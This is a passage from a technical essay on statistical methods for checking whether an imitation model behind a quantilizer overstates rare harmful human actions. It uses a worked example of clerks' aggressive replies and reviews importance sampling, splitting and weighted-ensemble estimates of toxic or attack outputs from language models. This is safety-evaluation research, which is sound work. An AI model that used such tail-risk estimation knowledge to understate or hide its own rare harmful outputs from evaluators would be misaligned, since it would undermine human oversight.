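Suppose the aim is to estimate h(A), the rate at which people take an action in A over all situations. Each response in A contributes its weight p(x)/s(x), every other response contributes zero, and the estimate is the average. The variance of a single contribution is

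Σ p(x)² h(A|x)/s(x) − h(A)²

Only the sum depends on s, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a floor under it:

(Σ p(x)√h(A|x))² ≤ (Σ p(x)² h(A|x)/s(x)) × (Σ s(x))

The last factor is 1 because s is a probability distribution. The two sides are equal when s(x) is proportional to p(x)√h(A|x), so this is the best proposal. Under plain sampling s = p, and the sum is simply h(A). If the event is rare enough for the h(A)² term to be negligible, the best proposal reduces the number of responses needed by a factor of

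gain = h(A) / (Σ p(x)√h(A|x))²

The square root appears because the clerk's response is still random after the company has chosen the situation. When the response lands in A with a small probability h(A|x), the indicator for that event has a standard deviation of about √h(A|x). If people are four times as likely to give a response in A in one situation as in another, the standard deviation there is twice as large, so that situation should come up twice as often.

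The same randomness limits how far any choice of situations can reduce the variance. The perfect proposal for an imitator has zero variance, but the best proposal for people leaves a variance of (Σ p(x)√h(A|x))² − h(A)². The square root of a probability is larger than the probability itself unless the probability is 0 or 1, so this variance disappears only if people's behaviour in every situation is certain. This is why Marchant and Rubinstein reach zero variance only when each item has one fixed label.

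For the clerks, the best proposal under the formula depends heavily on the question. The first question is what share of all situations are disputes with an aggressive reply, which is 0.0001. Only disputes count towards this share, so the best proposal consists entirely of disputes, and the gain is 0.0001/(0.01 × √0.01)² = 100. A relative error of 10% then takes about 9,900 responses, compared with a million under plain sampling.

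For the overall rate h(A) = 0.00208, the sum in the formula is 0.01 × √0.01 + 0.99 × √0.002 = 0.0453, and its square is 0.00205, so the gain is 1.015. The best proposal raises the share of disputes from 1% to 2.2% and saves only about 1.5% of the responses, because most of the staff's aggression is spread thinly over ordinary orders and no choice of situations can concentrate it.

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on something closer to the first question. In any situation, the imitator's probability of A can exceed people's by at most m(A|x), because h(A|x) can't be negative. Leaving out a group of situations can therefore hide no more excess mass than the probability the imitator gives to A there. For ordinary orders that probability is practically zero, so the company can ask people only about disputes, as long as it doesn't present the result as the staff's overall rate of aggression.

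### Three hundred disputes

Suppose clerks answer 300 disputes drawn at random from the context pool, and 3 of the replies are aggressive. The estimated rate is 1%, with an exact binomial 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The imitator gives aggressive replies a probability of 10%, which is at least 3.4 times too high, and perhaps almost 50 times.

That range for the overestimation factor is wide, but the estimate of the excess mass is much more precise. The difference between imitator and people in a dispute is at least 10% − 2.9% = 7.1 percentage points and at most 10. Multiplying by the 1% of situations that are disputes gives an excess mass between 0.0007 and 0.001, and the true value is 0.0009. When the imitator's probability is far too high, uncertainty about people's probability has little effect on the difference but a large effect on the ratio.

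If the company drew the situations for its 300 responses directly from everyday work, only about 3 responses would be to disputes, and there is a 97% chance that none of those 3 would be aggressive. The company would learn almost nothing about the one kind of situation in which its quantilizer misbehaves.

There is also about a 5% chance that 300 disputes produce no aggressive replies. The upper limit on the human rate would then be 1.2%, and the imitator's rate would be at least 8 times too high, with no upper limit on that factor.

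The imitator's rate should come from the same 300 disputes, because the imitator may be as sensitive to wording as the models Angell and colleagues tested.

### When no situation is better than another

The gain depends on h(A|x) varying between situations. If A is the top fraction q in each situation and the imitator matches people, then h(A|x) = q everywhere. The gain is then q/(√q)² = 1, so plain sampling is the best proposal.

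If the imitator doesn't match people, h(A|x) varies again, but the formula can then undersample the situations where the imitator is most wrong. Suppose clerks' responses land in the imitator's top tenth, A, 10% of the time in ordinary situations and 1% of the time in disputes, so that the imitator overestimates by a factor of ten in disputes. The best proposal for estimating the clerks' overall rate reduces the share of disputes from 1% to 0.3%, because clerks rarely land in A there and their responses vary less. This lowers the variance of the estimate by half a percent.

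In this case, the company should compare people with q separately in each kind of situation, rather than aim for an efficient estimate of an average. Each kind needs enough responses for the comparison to be meaningful, which is easy at q = 0.1. If the imitator is right, clerks should land in the top tenth in about 30 of 300 disputes, and 3 would be clear evidence that it is wrong. At q = 0.0001, the expected number is 0.03, and choosing situations doesn't help.

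### Learning the mix in rounds

The best proposal depends on h(A|x), which the company is trying to estimate. Marchant and Rubinstein handle this with adaptive importance sampling. They start with a guess at the response probabilities, draw a batch of situations from the proposal that would be best if the guess were right, use the responses to improve the guess, and repeat. For the clerks, the natural first guess is the imitator's rate, m(A|x).

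Suppose half of all disputes concern late deliveries and half concern invoices. The imitator replies aggressively to 10% of both kinds, but clerks do so for 1.9% of late-delivery disputes and 0.1% of invoice disputes, an average of 1%. Since the imitator's rates are equal, the first batch of 300 disputes has 150 of each kind. Say clerks reply aggressively to 3 of the late-delivery disputes and none of the invoice disputes.

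To keep so few replies from having too much influence, the company counts the imitator's 10% as ten earlier responses, one of them aggressive. Its new estimates are 4/160 = 2.5% for late deliveries and 1/160 = 0.625% for invoices. The first is four times the second, so the square-root rule puts twice as many late deliveries as invoices in the next batch, 200 and 100. The two kinds are equally common among real disputes, so each late delivery gets a weight of 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 and each invoice a weight of 0.5/0.333 = 1.5. The second batch should yield 3.8 aggressive replies over late deliveries and 0.1 over invoices. The weighted total is 3.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 3, and 3/300 is the correct 1%. This batch estimates the average as precisely as 380 disputes divided equally would.

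Each response keeps the weight that applied when the company drew its situation. Given everything seen so far, the next weighted response has the right average under any current proposal, so changing the proposal between batches doesn't bias the estimate of a rate. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that the estimates converge to the true value and that their errors become approximately normal, under conditions that keep the weights from growing too large and make the proposals stabilize.

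They also require that the proposal never rule out a situation that matters, and a proposal based on the imitator can easily do so. Suppose the company wanted the overall rate h(A) and used the imitator's near-zero rate for ordinary orders, unadjusted, as its guess. The first batch would contain no ordinary orders, and neither would any later batch, because there would be no responses to correct the guess. The estimate would settle at 0.0001, about a twentieth of the true rate, and more responses would only make the company more confident in it. The guess therefore needs a minimum above zero in every situation where people might act.

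The adaptive scheme in the example also moves responses away from invoices, where the imitator's probability is 100 times too high, and towards late deliveries, where it is about 5 times too high. A company that wants to know the overestimation factor for each kind of dispute should set a minimum number of responses for each kind.

Marchant and Rubinstein tested their method on seven public datasets. Four involve deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, and the others concern car insurance claims, card fraud and the sentiment of tweets. The most unbalanced dataset has 3,381 negatives for every positive. They estimated the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. They ran every method 1,000 times and compared the mean squared errors after 2,000 labels.

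The adaptive method was best or tied for best on all but one dataset. On one set of product records with about 1,000 non-matches per match, plain sampling and proportional stratified sampling had at least ten times the squared error of the importance-sampling methods. Proportional stratified sampling groups the items by classifier score and samples each group in proportion to its size. Both simple methods were competitive where the classes were better balanced. Adapting made little difference where the classifier's scores were accurate from the start.

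These labels came from the datasets, and each item had only one, so the method reused that label whenever it drew the item again. A clerk who sees the same dispute on two days may answer it differently, so the clerks' company faces the leftover variance that the experiments largely avoid. It shouldn't expect a tenfold reduction in error just because the method achieved one in record matching.

The first guess matters more when there are fewer labels. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to estimate F1 scores for image classifiers with under 300 labels, on categories that make up at most about 0.1% of the images. The method starts with a batch of 10 labels and doubles the batch each round. Between rounds, it recalibrates the classifier by fitting a non-decreasing curve that converts scores into probabilities that an image belongs to the category. When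 sampling from over a million images, the squared error fell below 0.01 within 100 labels, and the method needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing approaches. It beat both uniform sampling and importance sampling with uncalibrated scores. Poms and colleagues did not compare it with stratified sampling, because existing versions assumed budgets of hundreds or thousands of labels.

Part of their gain comes from looking only at the items with the highest scores, a restriction they relax from round to round. They accept that this may miss some true cases and bias the result slightly. For the clerks, a similar restriction to situations with a high m(A|x) would leave out the ordinary orders, which contain most of h(A), but would lose hardly any of the excess mass.

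### How far to trust the model's guess

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use model scores to choose which items people should label, with more mixed results. The closest to the clerks' problem is *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. The system draws items with probability proportional to their number of views times a risk score, plus a small constant so that every item can be drawn. It then weights the sampled items to correct for their unequal chances of being drawn. By the company's figures, which it gives only as ratios, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations with the same number of labels in three policy areas.

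Precision doesn't increase quite in proportion to the number of violations in the sample. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, where 0.5% of items broke the policy, sampling by risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Without the score, an interval that narrow would take 3.4 times as many labels, slightly less than the 3.8-fold rise in violations. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score, because the occasional low-score item in the sample then had a very large weight.

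Most of Pinterest's labels come from a language model that human reviewers check. This works when a written policy gives each item a correct label. It wouldn't work for the clerks, because a language model that answered disputes for them would be a second imitator that needed checking.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, replayed existing human judgments of language-model outputs to find out which uses of automatic scores help. The events were common, such as whether people prefer one answer to another. Sorting the outputs into ten bins by score and sampling each bin in proportion to its size was hard to beat. Without the bins, the squared error for preferences was 7% to 62% higher.

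They then used the scores to predict where human judgments would vary, and moved labels there. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic judge gave the answers in its top bin a probability of being good that was close to 1, so the rule cut that bin's labels from 25 to 5, but people rejected 23% of those answers. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme before using them reduced the error in 20 of 27 configurations, and making them more extreme increased it in 26.

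Benchmark questions with known answers gave similar results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, ask a smaller model each question ten times and give more labels to groups of questions on which its answers disagree more. This reduced squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling and saved 22.9% of the labels on average. Weighting each question individually by importance did no better than uniform sampling. The successful version also stays close to uniform sampling. It adds 0.75 to a measure of disagreement that can't exceed 0.5, so no group can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as any other.

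Item-by-item guesses are especially unreliable at the start, before any human responses are available to correct them. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), which combines cheap automatic raters with expensive accurate ones, makes this point and reports that a fixed sampling rate gave a substantial improvement in all its experiments.

For the clerks, these results favour using the imitator to sort situations into a few broad groups rather than to rank individual disputes by m(A|x). Almost all of the gain of 100 comes from separating disputes from ordinary orders. Finer distinctions might save about another quarter of the responses, as in the example of invoices and late deliveries, but they depend on details of a model whose accuracy is in question.

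### What a run of disputes does to a clerk

The proposal s(x)h(y|x) assumes that h(y|x) stays the same when s changes. This means a clerk handles a dispute the same way whether it is the first that month or the twentieth that day. If a run of disputes makes clerks short-tempered and doubles their rate of aggressive replies from 1% to 2%, the overestimation factor will appear to be 5 instead of 10. If clerks suspect a test and become more polite, the factor will appear larger than it is. Weighting cannot correct these biases, and collecting more responses under the same conditions reduces only the variance.

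This kind of shift can be large when people label rare events. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) study people who sort images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. They first reanalysed laboratory experiments in which students knew what share of the images were cancerous. When the share was 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As the share rose, students missed fewer and raised more false alarms. At 10%, taking a majority vote of seven students slightly increased the miss rate, because the students shared the same bias.

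Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 participants on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. About a third of the images came with feedback on the correct answer, and these were interspersed among the images of interest. The share of cancerous images was always 20% among the images of interest, but either 20% or 50% among the feedback images. The 50% share led participants to miss fewer cancerous cells among the images of interest and raise more false alarms, although the mix of those images had not changed.

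Besides balanced feedback, the researchers tried asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no. They then corrected the pooled probabilities with a curve fitted to the images whose answers they knew. When feedback matched the 20% share of cancerous cells, pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28% of those cells. Pooled and corrected probabilities missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

The people in the experiment are judging, while the clerks are acting, so what counts as a remedy is different. A cell is either cancerous or not, so fewer misses are an improvement if false alarms stay low. A clerk's reply to a dispute has no correct answer. The human distribution is whatever clerks do in their normal work, so a shift in either direction is an error. Balanced feedback, which works by moving people away from their habits, would make the check worse. The size of the effect may also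 differ between cell images and commercial letters, though it would be rash to assume that it is zero for letters.

A more suitable remedy is to mix the disputes with ordinary orders, so that the task resembles the clerks' normal work. Matching the real mix exactly would take 30,000 situations to obtain 300 disputes, which would lose the whole benefit of oversampling them. A compromise is to give each of 100 clerks 3 disputes among 27 ordinary orders. This takes 3,000 responses, but most are routine and quick. The 2,700 ordinary orders should also produce 5 or 6 aggressive replies, enough for a rough estimate of the rate of aggression on such orders, which a test with disputes alone couldn't measure.

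Giving each clerk only a few disputes also reduces the effect of correlation between replies from the same clerk. The interval from 0.2% to 2.9% treats all 300 replies as independent, but one hot-tempered clerk may have made all three threats. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of replies by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of replies per person and ρ is the correlation between two replies from the same person. If ρ is 0.05, 300 replies from 30 clerks are equivalent to about 207 independent ones, while 300 replies from 100 clerks are equivalent to about 273.

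The company can also test for a shift directly. It could assign clerks at random to two groups, one in which every second situation is a dispute and one in which every twentieth is. Aggressive replies are too rare to compare, since 150 disputes per group would yield only one or two in each, so the company should compare a common response, such as asking for a partial refund. If clerks do that in about 40% of disputes, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and a shift of 15 points would probably show. Such a shift would give the company good reason to distrust its figure for threats, though threats may change even if refund requests don't.

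## Having people continue actions that are already under way

Choosing situations well does not help measure the probability of an action that clerks almost never take in any of them. But such an action may take several steps, each of which can be fairly likely once the previous one has happened. Suppose A is now a full campaign against a supplier. The clerk holds back a payment, demands a discount for releasing it, sets a deadline, threatens to remove the supplier from the approved list, carries out the threat, and finally warns other buyers. If clerks take the first step in a tenth of disputes, and go on from each step to the next a tenth of the time, one dispute in a million ends in A. No company could observe enough disputes to measure that rate directly, but it could easily measure the rate of a step that clerks take one time in ten.

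### Six steps of one in ten

Splitting turns such steps into an estimate. Let A₁ be the set of exchanges that reach the first step, A₂ the set that reach the second, and so on up to A₆, which is A itself. An exchange can't reach a step without passing through the earlier ones, so

P(A) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × … × P(A₆|A₅)

The fraction of 600 new exchanges that reach the first step estimates the first factor. About 60 will reach it. Ten copies of each of those 60 then continue independently, and the fraction of these 600 copies that reach the second step estimates the second factor. After six stages, the product of the six fractions estimates P(A).

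With n independent continuations in a stage of probability pⱼ, that stage's fraction has a squared relative error of (1 − pⱼ)/(npⱼ), as in plain sampling. The squared relative errors of the factors roughly add up in the product:

(relative error)² ≈ (1/n) × Σ (1 − pⱼ)/pⱼ

A stage with probability 0.1 contributes 0.9/0.1 = 9, so six stages contribute 54, and with n = 600 the relative error is √(54/600) = 30%. This takes 3,600 continuations, each one step long. Plain sampling would need about 11 million complete disputes to reach the same relative error.

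The saving shrinks quickly if one stage is much rarer than the others. Stages with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0001 also multiply to one in a million, but they contribute about 10,000 to the sum, so the same precision takes about 111,000 continuations per stage. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) points out that, for a given number of stages, the variance is lowest when the stage probabilities are as equal as possible.

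L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin trace splitting to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work on the transmission of particles. Splitting moves runs towards the event by copying promising ones and ending others, without changing the probability laws of the process. RESTART, a 1991 version that became popular in telecommunications, stops extra copies that fall back below the level where they began. According to *Splitting Algorithms for Rare Events of Semimartingale Reflecting Brownian motions* (2019), this may raise the variance slightly but is often worthwhile because it avoids simulating copies that have almost no chance of reaching the event.

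Au and Beck's subset simulation (2001) comes from engineering, where it is used to estimate the chance that a structure fails. It works on finished samples instead of runs in progress. It typically keeps the highest-scoring tenth, uses a Markov chain to turn them into new samples that score above the same level, and repeats. Cérou and Guyader's adaptive multilevel splitting (2007) also sets its levels from the observed scores, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* treats the two as one method.

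Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, study a version that keeps n runs going at once. Each round discards the k runs that have made the least progress, keeping a fraction 1 − k/n, and replaces them with new ones that get further than any of those discarded. After J rounds, the estimate is (1 − k/n)^J times the share of runs that have reached A. They prove that this estimate is correct on average for every k, and that for large n both variance and computation are lowest with k = 1. The relative error is then about √(−ln p/n). For a rate of one in a million, −ln p is 13.8, so 154 runs give a relative error of 30%, and the total including replacements is about 2,300 draws. The replacements have to be made one after another, in more than 2,000 rounds, which a computer can do but a series of clerks, each waiting for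 the one before, could not. For an event as common as one in ten (q = 0.1), the method isn't worth using, because by the same formula it needs only about 15% fewer draws than plain sampling.

These figures assume that the draws in each stage are independent and come from exactly the right conditional distribution. Bréhier and colleagues consider this assumption a severe limitation in practice. Ten copies of an exchange share the same opening, so if some openings are more likely than others to lead to the rare event, the error will be larger than 30%.

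### Weighted ensembles

A reply from the imitator has no natural steps like those of a campaign, but it does grow one token at a time. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use this to split replies while the model is still writing them. Their method comes from molecular simulation and works as follows:

1. Start N empty replies, each with a weight of 1/N.
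2. Continue every reply to the next checkpoint by sampling from the model itself. Leave the weights unchanged.
3. Group the partial replies by some score of how promising they look.
4. Share out N places among the groups that contain any replies, with at least one place for each group. In the experiments, every group gets about the same number.
5. Fill each group's places by drawing from its members with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Divide the group's total weight equally among the replies drawn.
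6. Go back to step 2. At the last checkpoint, skip the grouping, finish the replies, and add up the weights of those in A.

Suppose the company starts 100 replies to a dispute, each with a weight of 0.01. After one sentence, 96 are polite and 4 are cold. Each group gets 50 places and keeps its total weight, 0.96 for the polite replies and 0.04 for the cold ones, so a polite reply now weighs 0.0192 and a cold one 0.0008. If 5 of the 50 cold replies end in a threat and none of the polite ones do, the estimated probability of a threat is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.004. At that rate, 100 plain replies would contain 0.4 threats on average, and most likely none.

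The estimate is unbiased whatever score guides the grouping. To see why, let ψ be the probability that a partial reply will end in A if the model continues it, and let S be the sum of each reply's weight times its ψ. At the start all replies are empty and their weights add up to 1, so S equals m(A|x). At the end ψ is 1 for replies in A and 0 for the rest, so S is the estimate. The remaining step is to show that S stays the same on average in between.

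Continuing a reply doesn't change S on average, because ψ before the continuation is by definition the average of ψ after it. For the redrawing, take a group with total weight W and n places. Each place goes to reply i with probability wᵢ/W and carries a weight of W/n, so the group's expected contribution is

n × (W/n) × Σ (wᵢ/W) ψᵢ = Σ wᵢψᵢ

which is what it contributed before. The score has dropped out. It can be any function of what has happened so far, even a random one, and it can change from one checkpoint to the next.

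A bad score increases the variance instead. For each group, redrawing adds W²/n times the variance of ψ within the group. So the score doesn't have to predict ψ accurately, as long as it groups replies with similar values of ψ.

Liu and colleagues estimated how often TinyStories-33M, a larger version of the model that Dorman and colleagues tested, turns a given opening into a toxic story, as judged by a classifier. For an opening about a girl and an old cabinet, they estimated the probability at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from about a million plain samples. Each run of the new method used 14,336 texts. A gain of 2 in the table means that plain sampling would need twice as many texts for the same variance.

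| Score used for grouping | Average estimate | Runs that gave zero | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's activations, later toxicity | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Toxicity of the text so far | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |

Grouping by toxicity brought 97% of the final texts into A, but its estimates varied more than those of plain sampling. Liu and colleagues explain that a short opening rarely contains any toxic words, so its toxicity score is of little use for predicting how the text will continue. The model's activations contain earlier signs. Two other choices of activations gave gains of 2.02 and 1.01.

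Even the best of these gains is modest. With a standard deviation of 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ on a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, a single run is usually off by about as much as the probability itself. The reference value is based on only 13 toxic stories and has a relative error of 28%, so the close agreement of the averages is partly luck. Two learned proposals did worse than plain sampling on this opening. Judging by the spread of their estimates, the method of Angell and colleagues had a gain of about 0.6 and the other had a gain of about 0.5.

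A second experiment used harmful requests to larger models, but most of the events it measured were too common to test the method. In one category the probability was 2.6%, which 1,024 plain draws would estimate to within about 19% of its value.

Weighted ensembles can also give more accurate estimates when the definition of the event is widened after sampling, which would matter more with people than with models. The company may decide, after reading the replies, that its definition of aggression was too narrow. A proposal built for the old definition may hardly ever produce the replies that the new one adds. In a test where Liu and colleagues widened the event and reused the old samples, estimates from the two learned proposals were about 60% too low, while those from weighted ensembles guided by activations were within about 2% of the correct value.

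### Finding a score, and pricing its errors

Every form of splitting needs a measure of progress toward the rare event. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate how often random inputs make a small transformer output a given token, a task they take from Wu and Hilton. Their measure of progress is the target token's output score minus the highest score of any other token, so the event happens when this margin is above zero. They start with a population of last-layer activations, drop those with the lowest margins, copy the rest, and move the copies with a Markov chain that keeps them close to a distribution fitted to ordinary activations.

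Whether this beat the older methods depended on how the errors were priced. For a true probability p and an estimate e, Parulekar and Liu propose the loss

∫ₚᵉ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

averaged over events with weights that make relative errors count about equally at every level of rarity. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the price of an underestimate against that of an overestimate. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low one costs about 4.8 times as much, and at α = 1 it's the other way round.

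When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the best of them on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the method that recombines parts of activations from different inputs did best. It tends to overestimate, which is penalized only lightly at that setting. Searching for inputs by importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, a weakness that Wu and Hilton's fitted curve had hidden.

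These results come from models with at most four layers, and some of the activations the sampler finds may not correspond to any text, so there may be no text to show a clerk. The loss is useful more widely, because the company should want different values of α for its two estimates. Underestimating m(A|x) can hide a dangerous imitator, and so can overestimating h(A|x), so α should be above 1.5 for the first estimate and below 1.5 for the second.

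In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn the score from labelled examples. They turn each case into a vector with a neural network, measure how close it is to known failures, and run subset simulation on that measure. They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, estimating how often small disturbances make a classifier change its answer. The average rate was 0.403%. SCARCE came within 0.001 percentage points of it on average, while standard subset simulation with a hand-made score gave 0.96%. However, events at this rate are hardly rare, and SCARCE used about 50% more queries than the standard version.

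For attacks on a language model, Wang and colleagues report a relative error of 2.6%, measured against reference values that are themselves uncertain by 28%. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the overall rate was low only because the researchers multiplied this success rate by an assumed share of hostile users. The estimate also relied on a correction factor calculated from labelled successes and failures. When that factor came from the wrong kind of attack, the error rose to about 42%. A company checking its clerks would need labelled examples of people doing the rare thing, which it doesn't have.

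A more useful result from their theory is that if no stage's estimate is too high on average, the chance that the running product ever exceeds the true one by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the company could divide an estimate of h(A|x) by 20 to get a lower limit with 95% confidence. This limit is crude, but showing that m ≤ r·h requires a lower limit on h. The final result of a weighted ensemble has the same property by Markov's inequality, since it is correct on average and never negative.

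### Handing a half-finished action to a clerk

All of these experiments sample models rather than people. Splitting human actions is therefore a proposal based on the mathematics, and none of these papers tests it.

A clerk would receive a dispute and make only the first move. The company would group the resulting exchanges by how far they seem to be heading towards A, copy the promising ones, and give each copy to a clerk to continue. Someone would have to play the supplier between the clerk's moves, and the imitator should face the same supplier so that the comparison is fair. The company would keep track of each exchange's weight throughout and add up the weights of the exchanges that end in A.

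Splitting can be used for human actions, unlike importance sampling, because its weights come from counting places in groups and don't involve h(y|x). Clerks choose every move, and the procedure only determines which beginnings get more continuations.

The imitator could supply the score. The company would run it a hundred times from each partial exchange and count how often it reaches A. The proof of unbiasedness holds for any score, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the imitator's tail probabilities, which the company doubts, are wrong. A poor imitator would only increase the variance, but the increase can be large. Random grouping in the toxic-story experiment needed between five and six times as many texts as plain sampling, and with clerks the company would have to pay for each response.

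### The clerk who would have begun it

People violate one of the proof's assumptions, which is that ψ, the chance of ending in A, depends only on what has been copied. A clerk's next move depends on who she is as well as on the letters in front of her, and nobody can copy who she is into the file. A language model satisfies the assumption because its next token depends only on the text so far. Bréhier and colleagues give a similar case, in which restarting a run is exact for a Markov process because its future depends only on its present state.

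Suppose 1% of clerks are hard bargainers who take each of two steps half the time. The others take the first step 1% of the time and, after taking it, take the second 0.1% of the time.

| | First step | Second step after the first | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargainers (1% of clerks) | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Other clerks (99%) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| All clerks, each finishing what they begin | 1.49% | 16.8% | 0.25% |
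| First steps handed to random clerks | 1.49% | 0.6% | 0.009% |

Handing over the first steps gives an estimate 28 times too low. Hard bargainers are one in a hundred clerks but one in three of those who take the first step, and the company loses that information when it passes the exchange to a random colleague. Collecting more responses won't correct this error. If the action had six steps and the later ones followed the same pattern as the second, the estimate would be more than a billion times too low.

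An imitator trained on complete exchanges could get this right by learning that 16.8% of exchanges containing the first step go on to the second. That rate is correct for the exchanges, although no individual clerk behaves that way. In the check, a perfect imitator would then appear to overestimate the probability by a factor of 28.

The error can also go the other way and hide a real problem. Suppose half the clerks take the first step 10% of the time to let off steam, but never take the second. The other half take the first step only 0.1% of the time, but follow it with the second 10% of the time. The true rate for both steps is 0.005%, while handing over gives an estimate of 0.25%, about 50 times too high. An imitator that overestimated the rate by a factor of 50 would pass, and the lower limit from dividing by 20 would also be wrong.

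### Going back to the same person

Returning each partial action to the clerk who began it removes the bias, but this is plain sampling with a pause between the steps. Suppose 1,000 different clerks each handle one dispute. About 15 take the first step, including 5 hard bargainers. If each of the 15 then continues once, about 2.5 complete both steps, and the relative error is 63%.

To gain anything from splitting, the company would have to get several continuations from each of the 15. With ten apiece, the relative error would fall to 47%, if the clerk could somehow answer afresh each time. Even unlimited repeats would reduce the error only as much as doubling the original 1,000 responses. Hard bargainers take the second step half the time, so the step isn't rare among them. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how many hard bargainers the sample happened to include.

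The same clerk can't answer afresh either, because unlike the imitator she remembers what she wrote the first time. She may repeat herself to be consistent, or do something different because she thinks the company wants variety. Waiting until she has forgotten may not help, because the hidden cause may be her mood, which can change in the meantime, rather than her character. If the 1% in the example were bad days instead of hard bargainers, returning the exchange to the same clerk a week later would give the same estimate as handing it to a stranger, which is 28 times too low.

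An easier remedy is to ask the clerk who takes a step to write down why, and to pass that note on with the exchange. This puts part of the hidden state into the file. Suppose that a note from a hard bargainer raises a random colleague's chance of taking the second step to 20%, while other clerks' notes have no such effect. The estimate would then be about 0.1%, which is two and a half times too low instead of 28 times too low. But people often don't know why they did something, and writing down a reason for a harsh letter may well make a clerk soften the next one. A colleague may also read the note as an instruction and follow it more faithfully than its author would have, which would push the estimate too high.

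The company can at least test whether handing a case to another clerk makes a difference. In the example, 4,000 disputes produce about 60 first steps. If 30 go back to the clerks who took them and 30 go to random colleagues, about 5 of the original clerks should take the second step, but probably none of the colleagues will. A gap like that would rule out splitting between clerks. Equal rates would be encouraging for that step, though a hidden difference between clerks could still appear at a later step.

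In some workplaces, handovers are a normal part of the work. If clerks share an inbox and whoever is free answers the next letter, exchanges pass between them more or less at random. The human distribution then describes the office rather than any one clerk, and 0.009% would be the correct rate in the example. Splitting would suit such an office well, provided that the clerks in the test see the same file, including any notes, that they would see at work.

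Where one clerk handles a dispute from start to finish, the company may do better to choose which clerks to sample. If past correspondence identifies the hard bargainers, the company can treat their character as part of the situation, oversample them, and correct with weights, as it does with disputes. A hundred complete responses from hard bargainers would be enough to estimate their 25% rate to within about 17%. Because hard bargainers account for nearly all of the overall rate of 0.25%, the same responses would also estimate that rate to within about 17%. Reaching that precision with clerks chosen at random would take more than 13,000 responses.

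## Asking people how likely the imitator's actions are

Even if the company oversamples disputes or hard bargainers, it still has to wait for a clerk to take the rare action. It could instead show clerks replies the imitator has written and ask how likely a clerk would be to send them. A clerk can judge a threat in seconds, even one that nobody in the office would send in years. These judgments could supply h(y|x), the number missing from the importance weights for human actions.

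Hardly anyone can say whether a reply has a probability of 1% or 0.01%, but people find it easier to say which of two replies is more likely, and roughly by how much. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) worked out how to turn such comparisons into probabilities. They needed a method like this because they wanted to compare people with language models at predicting the next token of a web page, and no person can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens.

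### From odds to an overestimation factor

Fix one situation and write m(y) and h(y) for the two probabilities of reply y. Let r(z,y) = h(z)/h(y), the number of times likelier people are to give reply z than reply y. The human probabilities of all replies add up to 1, so dividing them all by h(y) gives

1/h(y) = Σ r(z,y)

where the sum runs over every reply z, including y itself. This would take one comparison for every possible reply. Most of the sum comes from replies that people often give, so Shlegeris and colleagues draw candidates from a reference model and weight them. With the imitator as the reference model,

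1/h(y) = average of r(z,y)/m(z), over replies z drawn from m

Multiplying both sides by m(y) gives their preferred form, turned upside down:

m(y)/h(y) = average of (m(y)/m(z)) × r(z,y), over replies z drawn from m

The left side is the overestimation factor. Shlegeris and colleagues chose this form for its lower variance, since nearly every term is close to 1 when the model and people agree. For any single reply, the relative error doesn't change, because m(y) is the same in every term. The form helps when they average logarithms over many prompts, because the logarithm of m/h varies less from prompt to prompt than the logarithm of h, and they can compute the model's part exactly.

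For the clerks, y and z have to be cells, because any particular wording of a letter is extremely improbable. Suppose replies to a dispute fall into three kinds:

| Kind of reply | Imitator (m) | People (h) | Times as likely as a threat (r) | Term in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite query | 50% | 59% | 59 | 11.8 |
| Refund request | 40% | 40% | 40 | 10 |
| Threat | 10% | 1% | 1 | 1 |

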